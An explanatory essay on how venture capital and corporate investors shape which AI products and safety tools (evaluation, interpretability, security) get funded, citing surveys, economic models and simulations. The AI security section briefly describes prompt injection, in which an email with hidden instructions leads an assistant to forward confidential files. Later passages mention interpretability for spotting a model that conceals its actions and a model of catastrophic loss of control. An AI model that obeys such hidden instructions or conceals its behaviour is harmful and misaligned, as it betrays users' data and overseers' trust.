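# How investors' theses affect which AI products get built and which safety tools get funded

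## How AI companies are financed, and what theses, market maps and exits are

Venture capital is money that investors put into young, risky companies in exchange for shares. Many AI startups depend on it because they pay for engineers and computing long before their sales cover these costs. Another large source of money is corporate investors, which are operating companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers, that buy stakes in other companies partly to help their own business. In a survey of almost 900 venture investors, summarised in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gornall, 2019), the average firm screened 200 companies a year and invested in four. Such choices affect how much gets spent and also the direction of innovation, which is economists' term for which technologies get developed.

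Safety tools, which are products and services for evaluating, interpreting or securing AI systems, compete for this money too. Some markets for these tools grew, while others stayed thin, with few buyers, sellers or transactions. Investors may have overlooked the thin markets, or too few customers may have been willing to pay. Telling these explanations apart requires some knowledge of how AI companies are financed.

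### From seed round to exit

In a hypothetical case, two engineers have built a prototype of software that tests customer-service chatbots. It simulates thousands of customers asking about refunds and cancelled flights, and flags the wrong answers. The engineers have no revenue.

A startup's first outside money is a seed round, usually under $1 million, from a small venture firm or an angel investor (a wealthy person investing their own money). If a few companies start paying for the software, the founders raise a Series A round, averaging about $8 million, and later Series B and C rounds of more than $15 million each to hire salespeople and expand. These figures come from Lexxion's *Venture capital and antitrust*, a blog post by the competition lawyer Friso Bostoen based on data from the 2010s. The best-known AI companies now raise far more. At each round the company issues new shares, so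 the founders own a smaller part of it.

Investors provide money in stages because nobody knows at the start whether, for example, companies will pay to have their chatbots tested, and a seed round is a cheap way to find out. Staging also gives investors control, since founders who need another round must keep their backers satisfied. But it makes early investors dependent on later ones. A small fund often cannot afford the Series B itself (Lerner and Nanda, 2020, *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*), so it has to guess what the large funds will want in two or three years. Of 985 venture investors active in the United States in 2018, the top 50 had raised half the capital over the previous five years. The preferences of a few large funds can therefore determine the fate of a seed-stage company they have never met.

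A venture firm invests through a fund, a pool of money raised mostly from outside investors called limited partners. These include pension funds, university endowments, insurance companies and governments' sovereign wealth funds. Pension funds became important investors in the United States after 1979, when the Labor Department ruled that their managers could weigh an investment's risk against the whole portfolio rather than judge it alone. Limited partners commit a sum, which the firm collects in instalments, mostly during an investment period of three to five years. They have almost no say in what the firm buys. US funds commonly last at least ten years, according to Bennett, Dorsey and colleagues (2025) in the legal guide *Venture Capital 2025*.

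A fund for phone apps and a fund for new drugs have the same lifespan, for no obvious reason. Lerner and Nanda suspect that lawyers drafting the early agreements copied the terms of partnerships in property, oil and shipping. Limited partners also resist longer terms because they fear paying fees indefinitely to a firm that performs badly. If a fund buys into the chatbot-testing company in the fund's fourth year, it has about six years left to sell its stake, plus an extension or two. That deadline suits software companies, which can quickly learn whether anyone wants their product. It suits a new battery material much less well, because demand depends on a production cost that is very hard to forecast.

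The firm's partners charge an annual management fee, usually 1% to 3% of the money committed, and keep a share of the profits, known as carried interest or "carry", which Bennett and colleagues put at 20% to 30%. If a $100 million fund with a simple 20% carry sells all its stakes for $300 million, the limited partners first get their $100 million back, and the firm's partners then take $40 million of the remaining $200 million. They collect the fee whether or not the fund sells anything. Lerner and Nanda cite an estimate that almost two thirds of what venture managers earn comes from fees, which gives managers a reason to raise bigger funds and to spend the money quickly so that they can raise the next one.

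Even the most successful venture investors see over half their investments fail, and a few big winners produce most of their returns. So a partner looking at the chatbot-testing company will ask how large it could become, and may lose interest if the answer is a sound business with forty employees.

Investors usually get their return only at an exit, the event that turns their stake into money. The company can list its shares on a stock market or sell itself to a larger company. About half of exits were listings in the 1990s, but only about one in ten were by 2019, according to figures that Lexxion quotes. The two engineers will therefore most likely sell to a big software firm, or to a cloud provider that wants to build testing into its own service. A seed investor who can't think of such a buyer has a reason not to invest, even if the product works.

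### Theses and market maps

Venture firms find many of their deals by searching for them, which requires an idea of what to look for. In the survey, almost 30% of deals came from the firms' own searching and only 10% from founders who approached them. Most of the rest came through professional contacts, other investors and companies the firms had already funded.

An investment thesis is an investor's stated view of which kinds of company will grow valuable and why. A thesis favouring the chatbot testers might be that banks and airlines will hand their call centres over to AI and have to show that its answers are correct, so independent testing will become an industry of its own, as auditing did. An investor who believed this would look for chatbot-testing companies before any had asked for money. One who expected chatbot makers to include testing for free would turn the same companies down,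 however good their founders. An investor without a thesis would wait for pitches and judge each company on its team, product and early sales, which investors call opportunistic or generalist investing.

Fred Wilson, a founder of the venture firm Union Square Ventures, distinguished thesis-driven from thematic investing in his AVC blog post *Thematic vs Thesis Driven Investing*. A thesis-driven firm predicts where its field will go over five to ten years and tests every investment against that prediction. A thematic firm picks popular areas, such as online video or mobile, and fills its portfolio with companies that fit. Wilson thought thematic investing led to "bucket filling" and imitation. He expected thesis-driven investing to produce the best returns when the thesis was roughly right, and probably the worst when it was wrong. This was a practitioner's hunch. When a reader asked how the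 returns compared, Wilson replied that he had never seen data and doubted that anyone could compile it. Another reader complained that some theses are so broad that they would permit almost any web startup, so it is useful to check whether a thesis rules anything out.

A market map is a chart that sorts companies into named product categories, usually shown as boxes of company logos. Analysts at data companies make maps for paying subscribers, who include investors and corporate buyers. PitchBook's analysts update their maps every quarter, according to its *Help* page, and subscribers can also build their own. Venture funds draw maps for internal research and often publish them later. Tunguz writes in *Market Map 3D Animation* that Theory Ventures had used its maps privately since its founding before it put a three-dimensional version on its homepage. Funds publish maps partly as advertising,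 to show founders where they want to invest and encourage them to get in touch, according to the newsletter writer jamesin in *I built a website for venture market maps*.

The way a market map is made can favour categories that already have money. PitchBook's *Market Map FAQs*, from 2021, describe how its software grouped companies by the words in their descriptions and named each group after a central keyword. The software left out companies whose group was uncertain and, where space was short, showed those that had raised the most. Users could change all of these settings. But a reader who kept the defaults would see little of a new kind of safety tool if its makers had raised small sums and described their products in unfamiliar words. The settings don't show whether investors act on what they see.

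### What corporate investors want

A venture fund buys shares to sell them at a profit. A corporate investor may also want a profit, along with an early look at a technology, a company to acquire later, or more demand for what it already sells. Intel's venture arm, for example, invested in software companies whose programs ran on Intel's chips. Les Vadasz, who founded it, saw no point in a corporate venture unit without strategic reasons to invest.

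Corporate venture units differ in their aims. *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, classified 59 of the most active units and found that 21 leaned towards financial returns, 20 leaned towards strategic benefits, and 18 tried to do both. Most pay their staff more like business-development managers than like venture partners, who receive a share of investment profits (carry). Parent companies can also close units that are performing well, as General Electric and Xerox reportedly did. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2020) found that companies tend to start venture units when their own innovation weakens and close them when it recovers.

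Investors in AI companies are often also their suppliers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the FTC, a US competition regulator, examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general AI models. The report found that the cloud companies received equity and revenue-sharing rights and, to varying degrees, consultation or control rights. The developers also had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud services. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, spent that amount on other companies' shares in nine months of 2026. The spending prompted the question of whether Nvidia was paying for demand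 for its own products.

Many of the biggest investments between AI firms involve an investor and a target that also trade with each other. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) covers investments by AI firms in other AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Such deals made up 16.1% of the total by number but 46.4% by value. The value figure overstates their share, because it counts the whole of a funding round even if only one of several investors had a trading relationship with the target. A supplier can have good reason to lend to or invest in a customer, because it can see how fast the customer's use is growing and an outside investor cannot.

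A corporate investor's motives could help or hurt the chatbot-testing company. A cloud provider might invest at a price no venture fund would pay, because nervous banks will rent more computing once they can check their chatbots. But it might also turn down a profitable investment in the company if it had a competing testing product of its own.

### Three kinds of safety tool

Evaluation means testing what an AI system can do, how well it performs and how it misbehaves. The two engineers' software is one tool for this, and a typical buyer would be an airline team that has to approve a chatbot before customers use it.

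Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many steps. An interpretability product might let an engineer see which patterns in these numbers were active when the model gave a bad answer, then weaken one and check whether the answer changes. The buyer needs access to the model's internals, so it is likely to be a company that trains its own model or adapts one whose weights (the numbers set during training) are public. A business that rents a model over the internet usually cannot use such a tool, which reduces the number of possible customers.

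AI security tooling protects AI systems, and the data and software they can reach, from misuse and attack. For example, if an assistant reads a company's email, an attacker can send a message with hidden instructions to forward confidential files. This is called prompt injection. A security product might inspect incoming messages for such instructions and block the assistant from sending files to strangers. The typical buyer is the company's head of information security, who often already has a budget for such tools.

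Tools of all three kinds also differ in who benefits from them. An airline that tests whether its chatbot quotes the right refund avoids complaints and the cost of mistakes. When a frontier developer tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people protected are strangers who will never pay for the test. Economists call what a product earns its owners its private return and what it is worth to everyone its social return. The two returns are close for the refund test but may be very far apart for the weapons test, even though the tests can use nearly identical techniques. Similarly, a developer can use an interpretability tool to fix a defect that annoys customers or to find out whether a model is concealing what it is doing. Security tools include filters that guard a company's own files and controls that stop its AI agent from attacking someone else's.

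The gap is a familiar problem for venture capital. Lerner and Nanda worry that startups in renewable energy and advanced materials may go unfunded despite their broad benefits to society, though the focus on software may suit venture funds and their limited partners well. A safety tool that mainly protects people other than its buyer would have similar trouble getting funded, unless a law, an insurer or a large customer gave someone a reason to pay for it.

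### Overlooked by investors, or short of customers?

If few companies sell a certain safety tool and investors have put little money into it, the small total could mean either that investors neglected a good opportunity or that they looked carefully and saw no customers.

If investors were neglecting safety companies, they would turn some away, or value them at much less, even when their sales were growing as fast as those of funded companies in other categories. Some of the companies they turned away would later be sold for large sums. Others would gain paying customers once an investor funded them, even though legal and market requirements had not changed.

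If the shortage were of customers instead, well-funded companies with working products would struggle to sell them, or would move towards something easier to sell. Potential buyers would praise the tools but build their own or use free ones. Sales would rise after a new rule, an insurer's requirement or an expensive accident, and investment would follow.

The evidence will rarely be this clear. A company that never raised a seed round has no sales record to compare with other companies' records. Customers may not buy because the product is crude, and it may be crude because no one paid to finish it, in which case the lack of funding helped cause the lack of customers. Knowing whether the investment or the customers came first helps somewhat, but investors also invest based on what they expect to happen. A fund that expects a new law may invest a year before the first customer signs, and to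 an outsider this would look much like an investor finding customers everyone else had missed.

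## What economic models predict about which AI tools get funded

A venture fund's size sets a rough minimum for how large a company must be able to grow for the fund to back it. If a $500 million fund expects to own 15% of each company at exit, one company must sell for about $3.33 billion to repay the whole fund. If buyers pay ten times yearly revenue, that company needs about $333 million in revenue a year.

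Now suppose a startup tests whether new AI models could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks. Its only customers are the frontier developers, of which there are perhaps ten. If each pays $5 million a year, the startup's annual revenue can't exceed $50 million. At ten times revenue, the company is worth $500 million and the fund's stake is worth $75 million, or 15% of the fund. Even that valuation is generous, because buyers pay ten times revenue for companies they expect to grow, and this one has already signed every customer it could have.

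None of these inputs comes from data. They are round numbers, and changing them one at a time shows which ones matter.

| What changes | Yearly revenue | Company's value | Fund's stake | Share of the fund repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 million | $500 million | $75 million | 15% |
| The fund owns 25% | $50 million | $500 million | $125 million | 25% |
| The buyer pays 20 times revenue | $50 million | $1 billion | $150 million | 30% |
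| Each developer pays $20 million | $200 million | $2 billion | $300 million | 60% |
| 1,000 companies pay $350,000 each | $350 million | $3.5 billion | $525 million | 105% |
| The fund has only $50 million | $50 million | $500 million | $75 million | 150% |

A bigger stake or a better sale price helps only a little. The result depends mostly on how many customers the startup has, how much each pays and how big the fund is. To repay the $500 million fund from ten customers, the startup would have to charge each about $33 million a year.

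The last row somewhat overstates the return to small funds. A $50 million fund usually can't invest enough in later rounds to maintain its stake. If it owned 5% at exit, it would still receive $25 million from a single company, half the size of the fund.

The rule that one company should be able to repay a whole fund follows from how often startups fail. Ignoring fees, suppose the $500 million fund puts $20 million into each of 25 companies and hopes to triple its money to $1.5 billion. If 13 companies fail and the other 12 all reach the testing startup's ceiling of $75 million per stake, the fund collects $900 million, less than double its money. To reach its target, it needs a few companies with much higher ceilings.

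The rule can also mislead investors. A startup with an 80% chance of turning a fund's $20 million into $75 million is worth $60 million to the fund on average, triple the investment, as the fund wanted. A partner who looks only at the largest possible return would turn it down. A large fund's refusal is therefore weak evidence about demand. The startup may have ten satisfied customers and a sound business that could be profitable for a smaller fund or for a founder with no venture money.

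### Private and social return

A developer will pay at most roughly what a test saves it. Suppose a test lowers the yearly chance of a terrible accident from 2% to 1%. The accident would cause $10 billion of harm, but the developer would bear only $500 million of that in lawsuits and lost business. The test is then worth $100 million a year to society as a whole but only $5 million a year to the developer, so a startup selling the test can charge the developer at most about $5 million a year.

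This gap reduces total spending on safety and can also change which tools people build. Dijk, Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2021), in *How Do Start-up Acquisitions Affect the Direction of Innovation?*, model a startup that divides its funding between two projects. It shifts money between them until an extra dollar earns the same private return in both, ignoring any benefit to other people. If the startup captured half the value of each project, it would still divide a fixed budget correctly, because both private returns would be reduced by the same proportion. The division is distorted when the captured shares differ. For example, a startup that captures half the value of a refund-testing tool but a twentieth of the value of a weapons test will spend too much on the refund tool.

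Better-informed investors would not correct this, because the problem is a shortage of paying customers. Even a fund that understood the weapons test perfectly would see that each customer would pay only $5 million for it.

### The fear that later investors will not follow

An investor who believes in a product and its market may still not invest, because the next stage will need money from someone else, who might not provide it. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) call this financing risk in *Financing Risk and Innovation*.

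For example, suppose an interpretability startup needs $2 million to find out whether its method works on large models, and the chance that it does is one in four. If the method works, the startup needs another $10 million to turn it into a product, and can then sell itself for $40 million. Average proceeds are $10 million. Average spending is $4.5 million, because investors always spend the $2 million but spend the $10 million only one time in four. Investors as a group therefore gain $5.5 million on average, so the seed round is a good idea.

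That calculation assumes that a working method always attracts the $10 million. If later investors fund it only some of the time, the average gain shrinks, reaching zero when the chance of follow-on money falls to about 27%. A seed investor who expects a lower chance should refuse, even though neither the method nor its customers have changed. Each investor's caution then gives the others a reason to be cautious. Currency crises can work similarly, when traders sell because they expect other traders to sell, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf cite some of the research on them.

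The seed investor could protect the startup by providing all $12 million at the start. But if the startup spends the money whether or not the method works, investors lose $2 million on average. Staged funding made the project worthwhile because investors could stop early, which they can't do once they have handed over all the money.

The danger should be greatest for products that few other investors are looking for and that need several funding rounds before they earn anything. Interpretability tools fit this description better than a filter for chatbot messages, which might have paying customers within a year. A published thesis from a large fund could help even if its view of the market turned out to be wrong, because seed investors would learn from it that somebody intends to pay for the next round.

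Because of financing risk, the risk that no one will fund a startup's next stage, investors could all admire an interpretability startup and still decline to fund it. One large fund could remove this risk by credibly promising to pay for the next stage, but that promise wouldn't fix a shortage of customers.

### Inventing for the likely buyer

Most startups that reach an exit sell themselves to a larger company, so founders have a reason to invent what that company wants. Bryan and Hovenkamp (2020), in *Antitrust Limits on Startup Acquisitions*, model this choice with two established companies, a leader and a laggard, that sell competing products. Each product consists of many components, and its overall quality is a weighted sum of theirs:

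z = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + …

Here each x is the quality of one component and each λ is that component's importance. A startup invents a version of one component that is better than the laggard's and may also be better than the leader's. The startup can sell itself to either company or license the invention to both.

The model's main assumption is that the leader is far ahead. An improvement to the laggard's product then reduces the two companies' combined profit, because tougher competition costs the leader more than the laggard gains. For example, the leader might earn $110 million if it owned an invention and $85 million if the laggard did, while the laggard might earn $30 million if it owned the invention and $15 million if the leader did. Owning the invention is worth $25 million to the leader and $15 million to the laggard, so the leader outbids the laggard and then refuses to license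 the invention to it. The leader will buy the invention even when it is no better than what the leader already has, just to keep the laggard from improving.

A founder who expects to sell to the market leader will strongly favor projects that improve the leader's product. For example, one project might raise the leader's quality by six points and the laggard's by two, while another might raise the leader's by one and the laggard's by nine. Consumers would prefer the second project because its total improvement is larger, but the founder would lean towards the first.

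For safety tools, this would mean many products that fit the leading cloud provider's services and few that help a weaker developer catch up on reliability. Teh and Wang's *Startup acquisitions and merger policy* gives a similar example from cybersecurity, where startups design their products to work well with Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud to make themselves more attractive to buyers. Teh and Wang wrote the article as part of a research collaboration with Amazon. The prediction depends on there being a dominant leader. If several AI companies were close rivals, improving a weaker one's product could raise their combined profits, and the startup might do better by licensing to all of them.

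Bryan and Hovenkamp consider two remedies, blocking the acquisition and forcing the leader to license what it buys. Either remedy gives both companies the invention and brings founders' choices much closer to the ones consumers would make. Each also lowers the price the startup receives. They acknowledge that, other things being equal, high buyout prices lead startups to invest more in research. In their model, however, prices stay high only until the leader becomes a monopolist. It then has no competition left to prevent and pays much less for new inventions.

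The case for allowing buyouts rests on an idea Eric Rasmusen proposed in 1988, called entry for buyout. Some startups would never begin without the hope of a sale. Suppose a startup would cost $15 million to build and would earn $10 million on its own, so nobody would start it. If the established company could buy it, the two together might earn $100 million, against $70 million and $10 million as rivals. The sale creates a gain of $20 million. If the startup's owners get half of that on top of the $10 million they would have earned anyway, they receive $20 million, which is more than the $15 million cost of building it.

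Teh and Wang accept this argument only in part, because the hope of a sale need not encourage the most useful kind of entry. They write the gain from a sale as

gain = profit of the merged company − (incumbent's profit as a rival + startup's profit as a rival)

A more disruptive product hurts the incumbent more, which makes the incumbent more eager to buy the startup. But the product may also earn the startup much more on its own, which reduces the gain from a sale. Suppose that with the disruptive product, the merged company would make a profit of $105 million, while as rivals the incumbent would make $50 million and the startup $40 million. The gain from a sale is $15 million, less than the $20 million from the milder product. Making acquisitions easier would then push founders towards the milder product.

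Dijk and colleagues find similar ambiguity. In their model, a startup chooses between a project that competes with the incumbent and one that doesn't. After seeing which projects succeed, it bargains with the incumbent over a sale. The prospect of a sale can shift the startup's spending toward either project. A shift away from the competing project improves the direction of innovation when the other project's benefits go mostly to the public. Many safety tools resemble that other project because they don't compete with the models they check. By this reasoning, allowing acquisitions could lead to more safety tools than banning acquisitions would, although an acquisition can also raise prices by removing a competitor. Only data on actual acquisitions can show which effect is larger.

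### Why checking services sell badly

Unlike buyers of most software, buyers of testing and auditing often can't judge what they bought, even after paying for it. If a test finds nothing wrong, either the model is safe or the test was weak. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot assess its quality even after using it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems, because customers often cannot check a system's abilities and instead infer them from published scores. Customers then need some way to judge the scores.

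Suppose a thorough test costs $2 million and a superficial one costs $200,000, and both usually end in a clean report. A buyer who can't tell them apart won't pay ten times as much for the thorough one, so the careful tester must lower its standards or leave the market. A good reputation would help, but reputations form slowly when the failures that would expose a bad test are rare.

Companies often pay for their own evaluations. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and large companies still pay their own auditors. Dave and colleagues see the same risk in AI evaluation. A developer that chooses its tester and controls the report can avoid testers who tend to find problems. Control over the testing process can matter as much as payment. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta privately tested 27 versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard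 where users vote on answers. Dave and colleagues cite simulations in which testing 20 equally good versions raises the expected best score by about 50 points.

A testing company with only ten possible customers loses a tenth of its revenue when one leaves. Each customer can use the threat of leaving to bargain for a lower price or a softer report. The company must also spread the cost of designing a new test over few buyers.

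Developers can also do much of the work themselves. They know their own models, already employ people who can test them, and don't have to show an outsider their secrets. If four engineers and some computing can produce a similar test for $2 million a year, a developer won't pay a startup $5 million for one. At $2 million, the startup from the fund example has revenue of $20 million and is worth $200 million, so the fund's stake repays 6% of the fund. Academic and nonprofit researchers also publish free tests that any developer can run. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators' pay usually bears little relation to the value others get from their measurements.

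An outside tester can still offer independence, which a developer cannot provide for itself. But that independence mainly benefits other people, so the developer has little reason of its own to pay for it.

These problems affect some safety tools much more than others. A bank that buys a filter against prompt injection is one of thousands of possible customers. It bears much of the loss from a successful attack and sometimes sees that one got through, though it can't be sure how many the filter missed. Theory therefore predicts a larger market for AI security tooling than for tests of dangerous abilities. Interpretability tools have few possible customers too, and the biggest can hire their own researchers.

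### A simulation of the evaluation market

Dave and colleagues also built a simulation to study how test design affects developers, customers and funders. It contains six AI developers, an evaluator, a news outlet, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 one-month rounds. Each developer's model has a true level of ability, which nobody in the simulation can see, in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work (carrying out tasks with tools). The evaluator publishes noisy scores on benchmarks (standard tests), and the number of benchmarks grows over time to 13. Customers choose models partly by these scores and partly by experience, and funders give developers money to spend in the next round. In one version every decision follows fixed rules, and in another, language models play the developers, the funders and the regulator.

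Much of the market's apparent neglect of safety in the simulation is an assumption. The researchers set by hand how much each benchmark rewards each ability. The 13 benchmarks weight reasoning at about 0.26 on average, compared with 0.18 for customers, and safety at about 0.15, compared with 0.22 for customers by the end of a run. The researchers also made developers give benchmarks 80% of the weight and customers' needs 20% when deciding which abilities to improve. Safety has a separate budget line, which raises safety ability and makes accidents less likely.

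The simulated investors' behaviour is also an assumption. In the rule-based version, the venture funder favours developers whose market share is growing, especially if they are still small, have good press and have had few accidents. Benchmark scores affect its choices only indirectly, through market share and news coverage. Funders never sell a stake, so exits don't affect their decisions. In the main experiments, they fund only developers, not companies that make safety tools, so the simulation can't show whether investors underfund those companies.

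Its main finding is that keeping test questions secret can either narrow or widen the gap between a model's benchmark score and how well the model serves customers with matching needs. Developers can train for questions they can see, so an evaluator might keep the questions private to make the scores more accurate. When the evaluator went from fully public to fully private benchmarks, the gap narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened on the three that covered instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. It widened on the same three in all ten runs with language models.

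The clinical benchmark shows why. Its public version mainly rewards knowledge, while its private version shifts some of that credit to reasoning. Developers are stronger at reasoning because the other benchmarks have led them to invest in it, so scores rise even though hospitals get the same model as before. When the researchers kept the questions private but left the scoring weights unchanged, this consistent pattern disappeared.

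The researchers wrote the weights that determine which benchmarks get worse, and they didn't test whether any real benchmark has this property. For customers who care mainly about safety, four of the 13 results change direction, and both coding benchmarks also get worse. Dave and colleagues offer the finding as a hypothesis for others to test on real leaderboards. If it holds, a startup that sells private tests would also have to show that its hidden questions measure what the customer needs.

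A small side experiment simulated an evaluator that takes money from the developers it scores, selling them extra attempts at each benchmark and early access to new ones. In the two runs with language models, the average gap between scores and customers' satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer that began with the safest model gained about eight percentage points of market share while cutting safety's share of its budget by about two points. The direction of these results fits the worry about tested companies paying their evaluators, but two runs are far too few to show how large the effect is. Market concentration fell slightly in these runs but rose slightly, on average, in 30 pairs of rule-based runs.

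### Where a developer's safety computing comes from

A major tradeoff for developers who do their own safety research is that it uses computing power that could have served customers or improved the next model. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) examines which of these uses should be cut back. In the model, one developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Over the next 18 months, AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top human experts. A regulator divides the computing power to minimise the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, but must limit how much service customers lose and can't delay any step in capability by more than 12 months.

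Gan calls safety research customer-funded when its extra computing comes out of the customers' share. Customers get less service, while capability research continues on schedule. The term doesn't mean that customers demand safety or pay for it, and the model doesn't include prices.

In the main case, the regulator may take away 11.5% of the service customers would have received over the 18 months. Moving computing from customer service to safety research, with a constant split, raises safety research to about 15% of computing and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing most of the safety research early lowers it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. Rules that could also slow capability research do at most 0.91 percentage points better. The 75% is a judgment from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't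 present it as an estimate. Starting from 25%, the same approach lowers the risk to about 14%.

Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives. Per unit of computing, it reduces the danger 25% more than taking computing from customers does. But it also delays the day when capability research ends and its computing becomes available to customers. If customers could use all of that computing at once, the delay would sacrifice a lot of value, and taking computing from customers now would achieve the same safety with less loss.

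This result fails if customers can't use enough of the freed computing. In the main case, capability research becomes the cheaper source if customers can use less than 63.5% of the developer's total. It is also cheaper if the regulator can take more than about 30% of customers' service, since each further cut hurts them more. The same is true if nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, or if research slows only a little when it loses computing. Under Gan's assumptions, research slows little enough if halving its computing would reduce the rate of progress by less than about a fifth.

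The result also reverses if capability research already takes more than 64% of computing, and at least one developer may be above that share. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at most 27% of its computing spending went to serving paying customers, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan concludes that, on these figures, extra safety research should come from slowing capability work. But the 73% includes more than research, so the research share could still be below 64%.

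The model includes no investors or outside suppliers, so it applies only indirectly to safety startups. It does show that a testing company's fee may be only part of what a developer pays. Large tests run on the developer's own chips, and Anthropic has reported that demand for its computing has historically exceeded supply. A test with a cheap licence may still be expensive if it occupies thousands of chips for a week. Gan also gives the decision to a regulator that counts the whole danger to society. A developer deciding for itself would count mainly its own losses, so it would do less safety research and buy fewer tests than the regulator would want.

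## What surveys and field experiments show about how investors choose

In surveys, investors most often name the founders as the most important factor in their decisions. In the models in the last section, investors instead weigh a company's market, its likely buyers and its chances of raising more money.

### Why founders come first

The survey of venture investors cited earlier, by Paul Gompers, Will Gornall and two colleagues, covered 885 people at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The table shows how the 558 firms that answered the question about choosing investments rated each factor. The last column covers firms that invest only in software, information technology and consumer internet companies, the closest match in the survey to today's AI investors.

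| Factor | Important | Most important | Most important, software and internet firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management team | 95% | 47% | 50% |
| Business model | 83% | 10% | 10% |
| Product | 74% | 13% | 12% |
| Market | 68% | 8% | 13% |
| Valuation | 56% | 1% | 0% |
| Fit with the fund | 50% | 14% | 9% |
| Ability to add value | 46% | 2% | 1% |
| Industry | 31% | 6% | 3% |

The business model, product, market or industry came first for 37% of firms. Among firms that back only young companies, 53% put the team first. Healthcare specialists were the exception, with slightly more putting the product first (34%) than the team (32%).

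The survey describes large, successful firms better than the whole industry. Alumni of the business schools where the researchers had connections replied at rates of 19% to 37%, compared with 4% of investors found in a commercial database. But at least one person answered at 76% of the 50 busiest firms. Of the investors surveyed, 91% thought that startups worth over $1 billion were overvalued, and those who had invested in such startups were just as critical, so they weren't simply promoting their own deals. The answers predate the current AI boom by several years.

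Investors most often named the expected exit as the main factor in the valuation their firm offered. 86% of respondents called it important, and 46% called it the most important factor. The prices of comparable companies came first for 29%, and the size of the stake the firm wanted came first for 18%.

A low valuation can also end a deal. Firms that set a target return typically wanted five times their money back. If such a firm expects to sell the chatbot-testing company for $100 million, it can value the company at up to $20 million today, assuming the company issues no more shares. If it expects a sale at $30 million, it can value the company at no more than $6 million, and the founders may refuse.

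Many investors are less methodical than this. About 44% of firms said they often made investment decisions on gut feeling, and 31% of early-stage firms didn't forecast a company's cash flows.

Investors may not know what drives their choices, and records of past deals can't easily show it, because good founders also tend to have good ideas. In *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) separated the effects of founders and ideas with an experiment on AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors. Laws was AngelList's chief operating officer, and the company ran the test to improve its emails.

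Over eight weeks in the summer of 2013, AngelList sent 16,981 emails about 21 real startups to 4,494 investors, according to the 2014 draft of the paper. Every email described the startup's idea and how much money it wanted to raise. AngelList normally adds information about the founding team, existing investors and traction, meaning early signs of success such as revenue or user growth. It includes each type of information only if it is impressive enough, for example if a founder studied at Stanford or worked at Google. In the experiment, AngelList randomly hid some of the information that had qualified, so two investors could get emails about the same startup that differed only in whether they described the founders. The researchers recorded who clicked to see more.

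Investors who opened an email clicked 16.5% of the time. Information about the team raised the click rate by 2.2 percentage points. The estimated effects of information about traction (1.6 points) and the names of existing investors (1.0 point) were smaller and not statistically significant. Because the estimate for traction is only 0.6 points below the one for the team, the experiment is weaker evidence that early sales don't matter than it is that founders do.

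Investors who had never made an investment, about 18% of the sample, responded to all three kinds of information, which suggests that the details about traction and existing investors were informative enough to influence some readers. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that experienced investors considered traction and other investors' names poor indicators of the prospects of such young companies, which typically had two founders and three employees. Beginners may also have been less sure of their ability to judge a team, so they relied more on other information.

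Investors who specialized in the startup's industry responded to the strength of its team as much as other investors did. This suggests that a strong team matters at least partly because it can build the product. If it mattered only because talented people with other options would not join a bad project, specialists should have cared less about the team, since they could judge the idea for themselves. Bernstein told Stanford Graduate School of Business that even investors who can assess an idea need the right founders to carry it out.

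Clicking is a much smaller step than investing, but it does predict investment. Investors who clicked were 15 percentage points more likely to ask for an introduction and roughly 3 to 6 points more likely to invest. The experiment also shows that ordinary data can mislead. Among the emails that AngelList would have sent anyway, traction appeared to raise clicks by 3.7 percentage points and the team by 4.6, around twice the effects in the full experiment.

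### Where a thesis could still decide

Investment theses, which are mostly about markets and products, may matter more than these results suggest, because both studies largely cover choices among companies that investors were already willing to consider. AngelList sent each email only to people who had shown an interest in the startup's industry or location, and every version of an email described the same idea. The experiment therefore can't show how investors would have responded to the same founders with a different product.

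The survey has a similar limit, because a fund that invests only in software companies has no reason to mention software when it explains why it chose one over another. While 61% of firms specialised in particular industries, only 6% ranked industry as the most important factor. Fit with the fund came first at 14% of firms, more than any factor except the team. But fit can include a company's size, stage and location as well as a thesis, and the researchers didn't ask about theses directly.

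A thesis probably has the most influence early in the process. For every investment it made, the average firm considered about 100 companies, met the managers of 28, discussed 10 among its partners, investigated about five and offered terms to one or two. It therefore dropped more than 70 before meeting their managers. The survey results don't include the reasons. Some founders may have had unpromising CVs, but a firm can also reject a company at this point because it doesn't want to fund that kind of product.

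Impressive engineers may win over an investor who has no opinion about chatbot testing, but they won't get a meeting with a fund whose thesis rules it out. Even after a good meeting, a single sceptical partner may stop the deal, since about half of the firms surveyed required a unanimous vote.

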